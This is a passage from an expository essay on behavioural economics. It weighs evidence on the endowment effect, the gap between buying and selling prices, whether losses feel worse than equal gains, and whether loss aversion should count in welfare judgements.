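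The mug result is not secure, because *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) failed to replicate it. An earlier experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also counts against the view that confusion is the whole explanation. It used randomly drawn prices, and its 59 participants made 29 of the 31 expected token trades over two rounds. The same people made only 6 of the 14 or 15 expected mug trades, and the median seller wanted $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25. However, a token has its value written on it, so people may trade tokens correctly and still fall back on haggling when they have to work out what a mug is worth.

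Knetsch's swaps avoided this problem because nobody had to name a price. Plott and Zeiler responded in 2007 with their own exchange experiment, and the reluctance to swap disappeared when they changed how participants received their item and made their choice. Someone who receives a mug from an experimenter may take it as a gift, or as a hint that it is the better item. Misunderstanding and such hints probably widen the gap in many experiments, but it is uncertain whether removing them would close it, given the failed replication.

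### Trading experience

If sellers ask too much out of habit or confusion, practice should narrow the gap between selling and buying prices. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that it did not narrow consistently over four or five rounds of trading, though their figures are slightly less clear. In an experiment with 74 students, the ratio of selling to buying prices for mugs fell from 3.8 in the first round to 1.8 in the last. Trades rose from six to eight, still well below the 18 or 19 the researchers expected. In the auctions by Shogren and colleagues, the gap for candy disappeared by the third round.

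Buying and selling prices can also converge without any change in what people think an item is worth. In *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden consider the possibility that people in repeated markets move their bids towards earlier prices. If a mug sold for $4 in the last round, a seller who wanted $6 and a buyer who would have paid $2 may both shift towards $4. The gap would narrow because people copied the market price, so the later prices would be no better a guide to their preferences than the earlier ones.

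People with trading experience have been less reluctant to part with goods in some studies. In a 2003 study, the economist John List gave people at a sports card show an item and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Nearly half of the professional dealers accepted, about as many as standard theory predicts, but fewer than a quarter of the other visitors did. In a 2016 study by Tong and colleagues, people with trading experience asked for less than others when selling consumer goods, but offered about the same when buying.

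Dealers may have learned to ignore losses, or people who never minded parting with things may be more likely to become dealers. A dealer could also be strongly loss averse and still trade readily, because in Kőszegi and Rabin's model someone who expects to sell an item does not experience the sale as a loss. The dealers' willingness to trade shows that the endowment effect is not universal, but not what causes it in other people.

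### Fear of a bad deal

*A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect* (Weaver and Frederick, 2012) proposes that sellers do not mind losing the mug but dislike selling it for less than it normally costs. Suppose a mug is worth $3 to someone and shops charge $6. An owner would feel cheated selling it for $3, so asks for more. A buyer is happy to pay up to $3, since that would be a bargain. If shops charged $3, neither would have a reason to name a different price. If shops charged $1, sellers would gladly take $3, but buyers would feel cheated paying that much and would offer less.

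Most people would not pay the shop price for a random mug or pen, so in most experiments this theory, like loss aversion, predicts high selling prices and ordinary buying prices. To separate the two explanations, Weaver and Frederick varied the price that participants saw. They told 125 people what either a cinema or a discount store charged for a box of candy. In another experiment, with 155 people, they put different price stickers on a mechanical pencil.

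| Item | Price shown | Average selling price | Average buying price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy | $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 | 1.9 |
| Candy | $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 | 1.3 |
| Pencil | $2.29 | $1.51 | $0.68 | 2.2 |
| Pencil | $0.79 | $0.82 | $0.92 | 0.9 |

With the lower prices, the remaining gaps were too small to distinguish from zero, and most of the change came from sellers. A swapping experiment gave a similar result. When packs of highlighter pens and cable straps had price stickers of about $4, people tended to keep what they had received. When the stickers showed about $1, 49% traded, almost exactly the 50% expected if ownership made no difference.

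Defenders of loss aversion can reply that a low shop price also makes an item easy to replace. Someone who sells a box of candy for $1.58 can buy another for $1.49 and has lost nothing. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had already said that owners would not be reluctant to sell an item if they could readily buy a perfect substitute for less.

That reply does not work for an experiment with lottery tickets, which nobody could replace in a shop. Weaver and Frederick asked 368 people to price a ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $250. Some first read that the most common offer in an earlier study was $5, some that the average offer was $24, and some that such tickets paid out $83 on average. Buyers offered less after seeing $5 than after seeing $24, and sellers asked for more after seeing $83. The gap between buying and selling prices was smallest at $24, the figure closest to what people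 thought the ticket was worth. Loss aversion about possessions does not predict that the gap will shrink and then grow as the suggested price rises.

The same theory could help reconcile List's results with an experiment in Tanzania. Apicella and colleagues offered Hadza hunter-gatherers swaps of biscuits and lighters. People in a village that tourists often visited were more reluctant to trade than people who lived far from any market. Weaver and Frederick suggest that the isolated Hadza had no normal price in mind that could make a swap look bad, whereas List's dealers had learned when to disregard such a price. In *What Can I Get For It?*, Lunn and Lunn make the related argument that people hold back from trading because they are unsure of an item's value and fear a bad deal.

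Weaver and Frederick acknowledge that fear of a bad deal is itself a form of loss aversion. The reference point is the usual price rather than what the person owns, so selling below that price is a loss. Their experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that sellers are mainly averse to losing the mug, without casting much doubt on the idea that people dislike losses.

### Inertia

Gal's explanation for refused bets, that people do nothing unless they have a clear reason to act, also applies to mugs. Suppose both owners and non-owners have only a vague idea of what a mug is worth, somewhere between $3 and $7. At $5, neither has a strong reason to trade, so owners keep their mugs and non-owners keep their money. Owners will sell only at a price near $7, and non-owners will buy only at a price near $3.

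Inertia that comes from vague values fits the results of Knetsch's swaps, since students who liked the mug and the chocolate about equally had no reason to hold up the coloured paper to ask for a swap. It also fits the frequent trading of tokens, because everyone knew exactly what their token was worth. The token markets rule out several kinds of confusion, but they cannot rule out this inertia.

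Gal's retention design separates inertia from loss aversion by asking one group how much they would pay to keep an item they will otherwise lose, and another group how much they would pay to obtain the same item. People in either group who do nothing end up without the item, so inertia should not make the two amounts differ. With a λ of 2, someone should pay twice as much to keep the item as to obtain it.

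In a 1998 study by Strahilevitz and Loewenstein, people who had owned a mug for 20 minutes asked for more money to sell it than people who had only just received one. People were also willing to pay more for a mug if they had owned one that the experimenters then took away. Inertia cannot easily explain this second result, because these people had to act and spend money to recover the mug. Fear of a bad deal cannot easily explain it either, because the mug's usual price was the same for everyone. Weaver and Frederick accept that attachment to possessions explains the result better than their own theory does, and say that their theory should supplement the older one.

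### Testing whether λ predicts the gap

Each of these experiments tests how changing the conditions affects a group's prices. A more direct test of loss aversion is to check whether people who give losses more weight in gambles also have a larger gap between their own buying and selling prices.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) carried out this test in four surveys of US adults, reported in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*. They surveyed 2,000 people in 2015 and 1,465 of the same people about six months later, then 1,000 new people in 2016 and another 1,000 in 2020. Each person gave a buying price and a selling price for each of two lottery tickets. A typical ticket had an even chance of paying 10,000 points, worth about $10, or nothing.

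The researchers used lottery tickets instead of mugs to give loss aversion the best chance of predicting people's prices. A person might have one λ for mugs and another for money, and then we could learn little about their price for a mug from how they respond to bets. With a lottery ticket, every gain and loss is in money.

A version of prospect theory by Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden treats the $10 ticket much as Neilson and colleagues treated items of uncertain value. Sellers give extra weight to the chance that the ticket wins, and buyers to the chance that it loses. If the value function is straight on each side of zero, the gap grows with λ as follows:

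| λ | Selling price | Buying price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 1 |
| 2 | $6.67 | $3.33 | 2 |
| 3 | $7.50 | $2.50 | 3 |

Kőszegi and Rabin's model gives the same buying prices if people put equal weight on consumption utility and gain–loss utility, but the selling price stays at $5, so the ratios of selling to buying price are 1, 1.5 and 2. In both models, people with a higher λ should have a larger gap between the two prices.

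The surveys did find a gap between selling and buying prices. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected payout to sell it, but offered only 68% to buy one. Of the participants, 58% asked for more than they offered, 12% named the same price for both, and 30% offered more than they asked.

Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways, though not every survey used all three. The first was DOSE, the adaptive series of choices. The second measured the largest loss that people would risk for an even chance of a fixed gain. The third measured the sure sum that people considered as good as an even chance of winning or losing equal amounts. By each measure, about half of the participants were loss averse.

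None of the three measures of loss aversion predicted a larger gap between selling and buying prices. The ratio of selling to buying prices had a correlation of −0.03 with λ from DOSE, −0.07 with the largest acceptable loss and −0.40 with the sure sum. On that last measure, people who seemed more loss averse tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Using the difference between the two prices instead of their ratio did not reveal a clear positive relationship either.

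### Correcting for careless answers

Random errors in people's answers can hide a real relationship. Suppose that the true correlation between loss aversion and the gap is 0.5, but when people are measured twice, their two answers on each measure have a correlation of only 0.64. The researcher would then observe a correlation of 0.5 × 0.64, or 0.32. If the answers were noisier, the observed correlation could be too small to detect.

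Chapman and colleagues asked most questions twice, with different amounts, so that they could correct for random errors in the answers. If someone clicks the wrong row on one question, the mistake should not affect their answer to the other. They could therefore use one answer to estimate how much of the variation in the other reflected lasting differences between people, and adjust the correlations accordingly. Pairs of answers had correlations between 0.64 and 0.83, so they were far from random.

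They could not make this correction for DOSE, which gave only one estimate of λ per survey. Uncorrected error shrinks a correlation towards zero, but it would have to be very large to turn a strong positive correlation into −0.03 (margin of error about ±0.06).

The researchers also looked for the missing relationship in particular groups. Among 150 combinations of group and measure, six positive correlations and 20 negative ones passed a loose test of statistical significance. If there were no relationship in any group, we would expect about seven or eight positive results by chance. Some of the positive results came from people with the highest scores on a reasoning test and from students at the University of Pittsburgh. This may explain why Dean and Ortoleva found a positive relationship among students at Brown University in 2019. But the group with the highest scores had only 47 people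 in the relevant survey, so the evidence for an exception is weak.

### Buying and selling prices that hardly match

In the surveys, people's buying prices also barely predicted their selling prices. After the correction for error, the correlation between the two was −0.11. In five earlier lottery experiments with 790 participants in total, it was 0.13.

A correlation near zero is also hard to reconcile with the theory. As with other goods, differences in taste should raise the correlation and differences in λ should lower it, so it would be near zero only if the two effects happened to cancel out.

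Chapman and colleagues found that people's selling prices were closely related to their answers when asked how much money was as good as a fixed gamble. Their buying prices were related to their answers when asked how good a gamble must be to match a fixed sum of money. The researchers suggest that people treat the fixed option as something they already have, so questions about a fixed gamble resemble selling and questions about a fixed sum resemble buying.

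This could explain the odd correlation of −0.40. In the measure of loss aversion used, people state the value of a fixed bet, which is like naming a selling price. Someone who tends to give low answers to such questions will look loss averse on the bet and will also ask little for the lottery ticket, which narrows the gap between their selling and buying prices. The correlation probably reflects the format of the question more than people's attitudes to losses.

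One of the theories that fit the surveys is that people are cautious when they are unsure what something is worth to them. Someone who thinks an item could be worth anything from $2 to $5 to them may refuse to sell it for less than $5, in case it is valuable, and refuse to pay more than $2, in case it isn't. The same caution could make them avoid bets that mix gains with losses. But someone unsure of a ticket's value need not be unsure how to weigh a gain against a loss, so this theory can explain both the gap between buying and selling prices and the refused bets even if the two are unrelated.

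### A conflicting result from car buyers

Chapman and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022), who found the relationship that the surveys lacked. Gächter and colleagues asked customers of a German car manufacturer to value a toy model car. In one part of the study, 300 people each gave either a buying price or a selling price. The average buying price was €2.89 and the average selling price was €5.79, a ratio of 2.

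In the other part, 360 people gave both a buying and a selling price, and accepted or refused bets with an even chance of winning €6 or losing between €2 and €7. The median ratio of selling to buying price was 1.73, and the median λ from the bets was 1.33. People who refused more bets tended to have larger gaps between their two prices, with a correlation of 0.68. Age, wealth and education were related to both measures in similar ways.

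An obvious reason for the different results is that the experiments used different types of item. Buying and selling prices for the toy car had a correlation of about 0.56, and Weaver and Frederick found correlations of 0.52 and 0.73 for two kinds of chocolate bar. People seem to have a fairly steady idea of how much they like a toy or a chocolate bar, but they seem to work out the value of a lottery ticket afresh each time. If so, loss aversion might show up in prices for objects but be hard to detect in prices for tickets.

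However, Fehr and Kübler found no such relationship in a representative German sample when they measured the endowment effect with swaps. Their test was less sensitive because they used hypothetical bets and could record only whether each person traded. Their result still makes it unlikely that the type of item is the full explanation.

The participants also differed. The US surveys represented the general population, many of whom are gain seeking, while 71% of the German car buyers were loss averse in their bets. But differences in ability cannot easily explain the German finding, because the few positive results in the United States came from high scorers and students, and ordinary car buyers are not much like either group.

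The method may have strengthened the German correlation. All the tasks used lists on which each "no" left things as they were, with the owner keeping the toy, the buyer keeping the money and the gambler avoiding the bet. A person who says "no" readily will have a high selling price, a low buying price and a high apparent λ, even if they don't give losses any extra weight. Each participant was also questioned in person by one of 12 interviewers, whose manner could have influenced both tasks. The correlation of 0.68 is higher than the highest correlation between the three measures of λ in the US surveys, which was 0.49. It would be surprising if bets predicted toy car prices better than they predicted other bets, unless the tasks shared something besides loss aversion.

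The American evidence deserves more weight for lottery tickets, because the samples were larger and the researchers measured most things twice. For objects, the question is still open. A decisive study would ask the same people to price a mug and a lottery ticket, both as buyers and as sellers, and measure their λ with questions that do not let them answer "no" every time.

### How much of the gap loss aversion explains

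Loss aversion is strong enough to produce gaps as large as those in the German study. If people with a λ of 1.33 treat both giving up the toy and spending money as losses, their selling price should be 1.33², or about 1.8, times their buying price. The actual median was 1.73. But several of the rival explanations could also produce a ratio this size, so the match does not show that loss aversion is the cause.

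The candy experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gap remains when the fear of a bad deal is mostly removed. The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.3 and the average gap shrank from $1.34 to 38 cents, whereas no gap remained for the pencils. If reluctance to lose the candy caused all of the remaining 38 cents, it would account for a little over a quarter of the original gap. Its share could be larger, because the low price also made the candy easier to replace, or it could be zero, because the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

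Reluctance to part with a possession therefore probably explains some of the gap for ordinary objects, and more of it for things people have owned for a while or cannot replace. It explains little or none of the gap for lottery tickets. In both cases, a person's λ from gambles is a poor predictor of their selling price.

The gap between selling and buying prices is largest for goods such as clean air and public safety, which are also the goods we learn least about from these experiments. Weaver and Frederick note that their theory does not readily apply to such goods, because they have no usual price that could make a deal look bad by comparison. People might demand large sums because they would feel the loss strongly or because they object to selling at all, and classroom experiments with mugs cannot distinguish between these reasons.

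## Whether losses feel worse than equal gains feel good

A high selling price or a refused bet shows how much weight a person gives to a loss before it happens, but not how the loss feels afterwards. Kahneman and Tversky remarked in their 1979 paper that losing a sum of money seems to aggravate people more than gaining the same sum pleases them. Twenty years later, Kahneman wrote that nobody yet knew how far loss aversion extends to experience, according to *The Asymmetric Experience of Positive and Negative Economic Growth* (De Neve, Ward and colleagues, 2017).

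Researchers have since asked people to predict how they would feel about gains and losses, and to report how they actually feel about them. The predictions cannot replace the reports, because people are often wrong about their future feelings.

### Expected and actual feelings

In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) gave some of their 54 participants $5 and had them play a computer guessing game. Players finished either $4 up or $4 down, then rated their happiness every 30 seconds for two minutes. The other participants only watched a game and predicted how they would have felt. They expected a $4 loss to change their mood more than a $4 gain, but among the people who played, winners were no happier than losers.

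This is weaker evidence against loss aversion than it looks. Only about 25 people played, and people presumably feel at least slightly better after winning $4 than after losing $4. The test didn't detect even that difference, so it can't show whether losses matter twice as much as gains.

In the second experiment, 51 students received $5 and then won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. Before the toss, they predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. Those who lost felt better than they had predicted at both times, while those who won felt about as good as they had predicted. The 12 losers who were also asked about their thoughts had mostly expected to feel disappointed, but afterwards most of them thought about still being $2 ahead.

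Because the same students predicted their feelings and then reported them, this experiment gives good evidence that people overestimate how much a small loss will bother them. It gives less evidence that equal gains and losses feel equally strong, because the amounts were unequal. If losing $3 and winning $5 had equally strong effects, each dollar lost would still have counted about 1.7 times as much as each dollar won.

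Critics can also object that the students were gambling with money they had been given. Kermer and colleagues reply that people soon treat a gift as their own, and that these students did expect the loss to hurt. But students who lost could easily console themselves that the money had been a gift, which someone who loses their savings can't do. The researchers accept that large losses may hurt more than equal gains feel good, though they expect people to overestimate the difference.

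Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report similar mistakes about serious setbacks. People overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up, and academics overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being refused tenure. Students also overestimated how happy a desirable dormitory would make them. If people exaggerated good and bad outcomes equally, the ratio between the two would stay the same. Loss aversion is a forecasting error only to the extent that people exaggerate losses more than gains, as the students in the coin-toss study did.

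People's choices also seem to be a poor guide to how they feel afterwards. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reviewed the coin-toss research and a 2014 study by Rutledge and others, and concluded that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion they show when deciding.

### One scale or two

Researchers can compare a pain with a pleasure only if a point on their scale means the same amount of feeling for both. Suppose the worst loss someone can imagine would lower their mood by 100 units, and the best gain would raise it by 50. On a scale from −5 to +5, they might rate that loss −5 and that gain +5. Each point then represents 20 units of mood for losses but only 10 for gains. If losing $200 would lower their mood by 60 units and winning $200 would raise it by 30, they will rate the loss −3 and the gain +3, even though the loss has twice the effect.

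McGraw, Larsen and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Gains and Losses*, argue that when people rate feelings on such scales, they naturally compare losses with other losses and gains with other gains. They asked people to imagine an even bet to win or lose $200. On a scale from pain to pleasure, people gave the two outcomes almost equally strong ratings. When asked which outcome would feel more intense, most people chose the loss. These direct comparisons also predicted who would accept the bet, which McGraw and colleagues took as a reason to prefer them to the separate ratings.

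That is a good reason if the aim is to explain choices, but a weaker one for learning how people will feel. Someone who wrongly believes that losses hurt more will both pick the loss as more intense and refuse the bet. People's answers also show only which feeling they expect to be stronger, not how much stronger.

Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, offer a different explanation for the equal ratings. Before 151 people imagined the $200 bet, Berman and Mellers asked them how they felt. The average was +1.34 on a scale from −5 to +5, not the neutral mood researchers had assumed. The average rating was 4.26 for winning and −3.54 for losing, so the gain has the larger effect when measured from zero. But compared with how people felt at the start, losing lowers the rating by 4.88, while winning raises it by only 2.92.

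The team then asked people to imagine different starting points. The changes in their average ratings were:

| Starting point and change | Effect of the loss | Effect of the gain | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of $60,000, plus or minus $10,000 | 3.88 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| Salary of $20,000, plus or minus $10,000 | 1.49 | 4.55 | 0.3 |
| Commute of 20 minutes, plus or minus 20 minutes | 4.24 | 2.22 | 1.9 |
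| Commute of 40 minutes, plus or minus 20 minutes | 2.02 | 3.74 | 0.5 |

Mellers and colleagues conclude that people are loss averse when they start from something pleasant and gain seeking when they start from something unpleasant. The result for the low salary is hard to accept as a measure of welfare. A fall from $20,000 to $10,000 halves a person's income, yet it had only a third of the effect of a rise to $30,000. The scale may partly explain this, since people who rate their starting point at −2.4 have little room to go down and plenty to go up. The researchers doubt this because no average reached the end of the scale, but individual answers could have. When they asked directly which change would cause stronger emotions, 63% of people with the low salary and 82% of those with the long commute chose the loss.

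The amount of money also matters. Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues (2007), in *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*, found that small gains affected feelings more than small losses did, and suggested that people can easily dismiss a small loss. Their scale ran from negative to positive, so Mukherjee, Sahay and colleagues (2017), in *Is loss-aversion magnitude-dependent?*, repeated the test in India but asked people to compare winning and losing directly. For a bet of 5 rupees, 78% said that winning and losing would affect them equally. For 500 rupees, which bought about as much food as $25 would in the United States, 65% said that losing would affect them more and 25% said that winning would.

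Even at 500 rupees, the difference depended on the context. When Mukherjee and colleagues described the 500 rupees as a change in the price of a 5,100-rupee purchase, 39% said a price rise would affect them more and 56% said a price cut would. *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* helps to explain this. Across eight studies with 4,999 participants, it found that comparisons change how people feel about bad outcomes more than how they feel about good ones, in both expected and actual feelings. A large sum in the background therefore makes a loss seem smaller but has less effect on how a gain feels.

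### The logarithmic benchmark

Household surveys can measure how people respond to larger losses that actually happened. But an extra dollar matters less to people who have more money, so a fall in income should lower well-being more than an equal rise increases it, even if nobody is loss averse. Researchers need to know how large this difference is before they attribute any remaining difference to loss aversion.

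A common assumption is that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. If income changes by a fraction x, then

effect of a fall = −ln(1 − x)

effect of a rise = ln(1 + x)

The person's starting income cancels out, so the ratio is the same for rich and poor:

| Change in income | Effect of the fall | Effect of the rise | Fall ÷ rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.095 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.223 | 1.3 |
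| 50% | 0.693 | 0.405 | 1.7 |
| 62% | 0.968 | 0.482 | 2.0 |

If a fall in income has twice the effect of an equal percentage rise, the logarithmic curve explains very little of the difference when the change is 10%, and all of it when the change is 62%. A more sharply bent curve raises the predicted ratio of loss to gain, but only slightly for small changes. On the logarithmic curve, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If it were worth a quarter as much, the ratio for a 10% change would be 1.2.

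### Rises and falls in household income

In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, Boyce, Wood and colleagues (2013) measured changes in the logarithm of income, so a fall from $50,000 to $45,000 is exactly as large as a rise from $45,000 to $50,000. If well-being rises in proportion to the logarithm of income, the two changes should have equal and opposite effects, and any difference in size needs another explanation.

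They used yearly interviews with 28,723 people in Germany between 2001 and 2009, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Their estimates imply the following effects, in standard deviations of life satisfaction:

| Fall, and the rise that reverses it | Effect of the fall | Effect of the rise | Fall ÷ rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between $50,000 and $45,000 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 4.4 |
| Between $50,000 and $25,000 | 0.082 | 0.037 | 2.2 |
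| Between $50,000 and $18,400 | 0.112 | 0.053 | 2.1 |

Boyce and colleagues report a ratio of about 2 and note that it matches the usual estimates from choices. But that figure is for the last row, where income falls by almost two-thirds. The ratio is higher for small changes because, in their model, any fall in income lowers satisfaction by a fixed 0.014, plus an amount that depends on the size of the fall. For a 1% change, the model gives a ratio of about 28, which is hard to believe. The German data therefore support an asymmetry but don't establish how large it is.

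The effects are small. On the 0–10 scale, the fall to $45,000 lowers life satisfaction by about 0.04 points, and halving a household's income lowers it by about 0.14. In a British survey of 20,570 people, Boyce and colleagues found that income rises did not detectably reduce psychological distress, while a fall in income of almost two-thirds added about a tenth of a symptom on a 12-item checklist.

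Job loss, illness and divorce can lower both income and happiness, so the researchers adjusted for changes in employment, health and family circumstances. In Germany, this reduced the additional effect of larger falls from 0.081 to 0.045 per unit of log income, so these changes explained almost half of that part of the asymmetry. Events the survey missed, such as a demotion or a dispute at work, could explain some of the rest. But adjusting for health could hide part of the real effect if losing income makes people ill.

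Surprise could also contribute. Many employees expect a pay rise every year, and in Kőszegi and Rabin's model an expected rise is not a gain. If pay cuts are more often unexpected, they will have a larger effect for that reason alone.

A logarithmic curve may also be wrong for people near the poverty line. *Examining the relationship between income and both mental and physical health* describes how Thomson and colleagues reviewed 136 papers and found that mental health improved more when a rise in income lifted people out of poverty than when it did not. Well-being may therefore change steeply with income around that line. If more people in a survey fell below the line than climbed above it, falls in income would appear to affect well-being more than rises, even without loss aversion.

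### Recessions and booms

De Neve and colleagues compared life satisfaction in years when economies shrank and years when they grew. They used three surveys with more than four million responses in total, and estimated separate effects for contraction and growth:

| Survey | Effect of a 1% contraction | Effect of 1% growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll, 157 countries, 2005–2013 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 5.8 |
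| Eurobarometer, 15 European countries, 1973–2013 | 0.058 | 0.009 | 6.3 |
| US health survey, by state and quarter, 2005–2010 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 1.5 |

The effects are again in standard deviations. If wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income, a 1% loss would matter only 1.01 times as much as a 1% gain, so diminishing returns to income cannot explain these ratios. However, the estimates are imprecise. In the Gallup data, the effect of growth was too small to distinguish from zero, which makes the ratio unreliable. The two American estimates differ by less than their margins of error, though allowing for a delay of one quarter made the asymmetry clearer.

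Recessions also do more than lower average income. Adjusting for unemployment reduced the effect of a contraction by a fifth in the Gallup data and by more than a third in Europe. People who keep their jobs may worry about losing them, which is a response more to a possible future loss than to one that has happened. De Neve and colleagues still found an asymmetry after adjusting for people's expectations about the economy, but they leave open whether the relationship is causal.

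Their evidence on daily emotions is useful because life satisfaction is a judgement, and people may reach it by comparing this year with last year. Gallup also asked people whether they had felt certain emotions for much of the previous day. A 10% economic contraction was associated with a rise of about 3 percentage points in the share reporting stress and a fall of nearly 4 points in the share reporting enjoyment. Economic growth had no detectable relationship with stress or enjoyment.

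Large falls in income probably affect people more than equal rises, and by more than a logarithmic curve predicts. A ratio of about 2 is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could be closer to 1, because other things that happen when incomes fall may explain much of the difference. There is no good evidence that losing a few dollars feels worse than gaining the same amount feels good.

### How long the difference lasts

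The coin-toss experiment followed people for ten minutes, and the German study compared one year with the next, so neither can show whether the additional effect of a loss persists. People's expectations also matter. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* points out that a temporary change in income may affect mental health less than one that people expect to be permanent.

De Neve and colleagues suggest that if people are four times as sensitive to contraction as to growth, two years of recession can cancel the benefit of eight years of growth. If this asymmetry never faded, someone whose income repeatedly rose and fell by equal amounts would end each cycle less satisfied than before, without becoming any poorer. That is implausible over a lifetime, so at least part of the extra effect of losses must wear off.

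The pain of a loss need not wear off quickly. De Neve and colleagues found that a contraction of a given size did more damage with each further year of a long recession, the opposite of what we would expect if people were getting used to it. *Extreme wealth loss and subsequent mental well-being among adults aged ≥50 years* (2026) tracked older people in China, Mexico and the United States. Those who had lost much of their wealth tended to have more symptoms of depression and lower life satisfaction. In China and Mexico the difference persisted across later interviews, while in the United States it changed over time. The study did not compare these people with others who had become much richer, so we cannot tell from it whether the pain of a large loss lasts longer than the pleasure of an equal gain.

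## Should the extra weight on losses count in judging welfare?

Even if researchers knew exactly how a loss feels and how long the feeling lasts, someone would still have to decide how much it should count when judging a policy. This is difficult because loss-averse people can rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders, depending on which one they start from.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) give the example of a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and the other with frequent power cuts. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply liked their own service best, and only about 6% wanted the other group's service, even at a 30% lower price. Among customers with frequent power cuts, 58% liked their own service best, and about 6% wanted the reliable supply at a 30% higher price.

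Habit could explain some of this. But if loss aversion explains it, an official planning the supply for a new town can't tell from these choices which service would make people better off. Economists usually infer that people are better off with what they choose, but here that supports both answers.

The four main proposals for dealing with the problem are to count the extra weight on losses as part of welfare, to remove it as an error, to report the whole range of values that people's choices support, or to judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

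### Preference or error

On the natural reading of Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person's welfare includes both consumption utility and gain–loss utility. On this view, someone who loses a mug is worse off because they can no longer use it and because they suffer from losing it. The best argument for this view is that it respects both people's choices and their feelings. Large falls in income probably affect people more than equal rises, so ignoring this difference would leave out some of the harm.

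The main objection to counting the extra weight is that a government could then raise welfare by getting people to expect less. If customers came to see a weekly power cut as normal, it would no longer feel like a loss, and they would count as better off with the same bad supply. People may also overestimate how much a loss will bother them, as the students studied by Kermer and colleagues did. This supports counting the feelings people actually have after a loss, which could be weaker than their λ suggests.

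Others regard the extra weight as an error. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky themselves described the consequences of such departures from expected utility as "normatively unacceptable", and Oprea argues that policy should not accommodate them. The best argument for this view is that trivial details can move the reference point. In the Rotterdam experiment, fewer students chose the safe option when the researchers described the same final sums without a loss. It is hard to see why the description should change which option is better for a student.

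Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, developed corrections for the errors in people's stated utilities. One common way to measure the value of living with an illness is to ask about an imaginary treatment that would cure the patient with probability p and otherwise kill them. The researcher looks for the p at which the patient is indifferent between the treatment and staying ill. Under expected utility theory, this p is the value of life with the illness on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

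However, a patient may treat their present health as the reference point, so that the cure is a gain and death is a loss. If h is the value of life with the illness and the patient takes probabilities at face value, they are indifferent when

p × (1 − h) = λ × (1 − p) × h

which gives

h = p ÷ [p + λ(1 − p)]

Suppose a patient wants at least a 90% chance of a cure. Without a correction, h is 0.90. Correcting for loss aversion with a λ of 2.25 lowers h to 0.80, and also correcting for probability weighting, using Tversky and Kahneman's weights, lowers it to about 0.65. The value of a cure is 1 − h, so it rises from 0.10 to 0.20 with the first correction and to about 0.35 with both. In this case, removing loss aversion would give a health service reason to spend at least twice as much on the cure.

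Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend the corrected values when researchers can't hold interactive sessions to correct the biases. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between this method and another, which fixes the probabilities and asks which guaranteed outcome would be as good as the gamble. That is evidence that the corrections remove an effect of how the question is asked. But both methods could still leave out something the patient cares about, even when their results agree.

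Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, doubts that prospect theory's utility function measures what its proponents intend, and objects that this kind of correction imposes risk neutrality. Once an analyst removes loss aversion and probability weighting, they judge options only by the average value of the outcomes. A patient who understands the treatment perfectly and still doesn't want to gamble with their life may have a real preference that the correction ignores.

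Correcting with an average λ can also make some patients' answers less accurate. If a patient whose own λ is 0.5 asks for a 90% chance of a cure, the formula gives an h of about 0.95. Using a λ of 2.25 instead gives 0.80, which is further from 0.95 than the uncorrected answer of 0.90.

The correction also assumes that people give losses too much weight, but they could instead be giving gains too little. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, show that either mistake can produce the same behaviour. If an owner wants $10 for a mug and a buyer offers $5, we cannot tell from their choices whose price is wrong. Reck and Seibold think it more likely that people overweight losses, partly because brain studies link loss aversion to activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. But if the extra weight comes from a real emotional reaction, it is harder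 to dismiss as an error.

### Ranges and opportunities

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to assess welfare without deciding which of two conflicting choices is right. Under their criterion, A is better for someone than B if that person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the circumstances of the choice.

The person in the earlier example has a λ of 2, would pay $2.50 for a mug and would sell it for $10. If they lose the mug and receive $12, they are better off, judged by every choice they make. If they receive $2 instead, they are worse off. For any sum between $2.50 and $10, the criterion doesn't determine whether they are better or worse off.

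One advantage of this approach is that the analyst doesn't need a theory about what people really want. But it often gives no answer where people most need one, since disputes about compensation tend to involve sums inside the range. Each new way of asking the question can also widen the range, even if it confuses people. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude choices that people made under a misunderstanding, but then the analyst has to decide what counts as a mistake.

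Sugden argues that public decision-makers should state their value judgements openly instead of presenting them as discoveries about people's true preferences. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. On this view, it is good for the mug's owner to be free to keep it or sell it at any price a buyer will pay. If the owner wants $10 today for a mug they would not have bought for $5 yesterday, nobody has to decide which price is correct.

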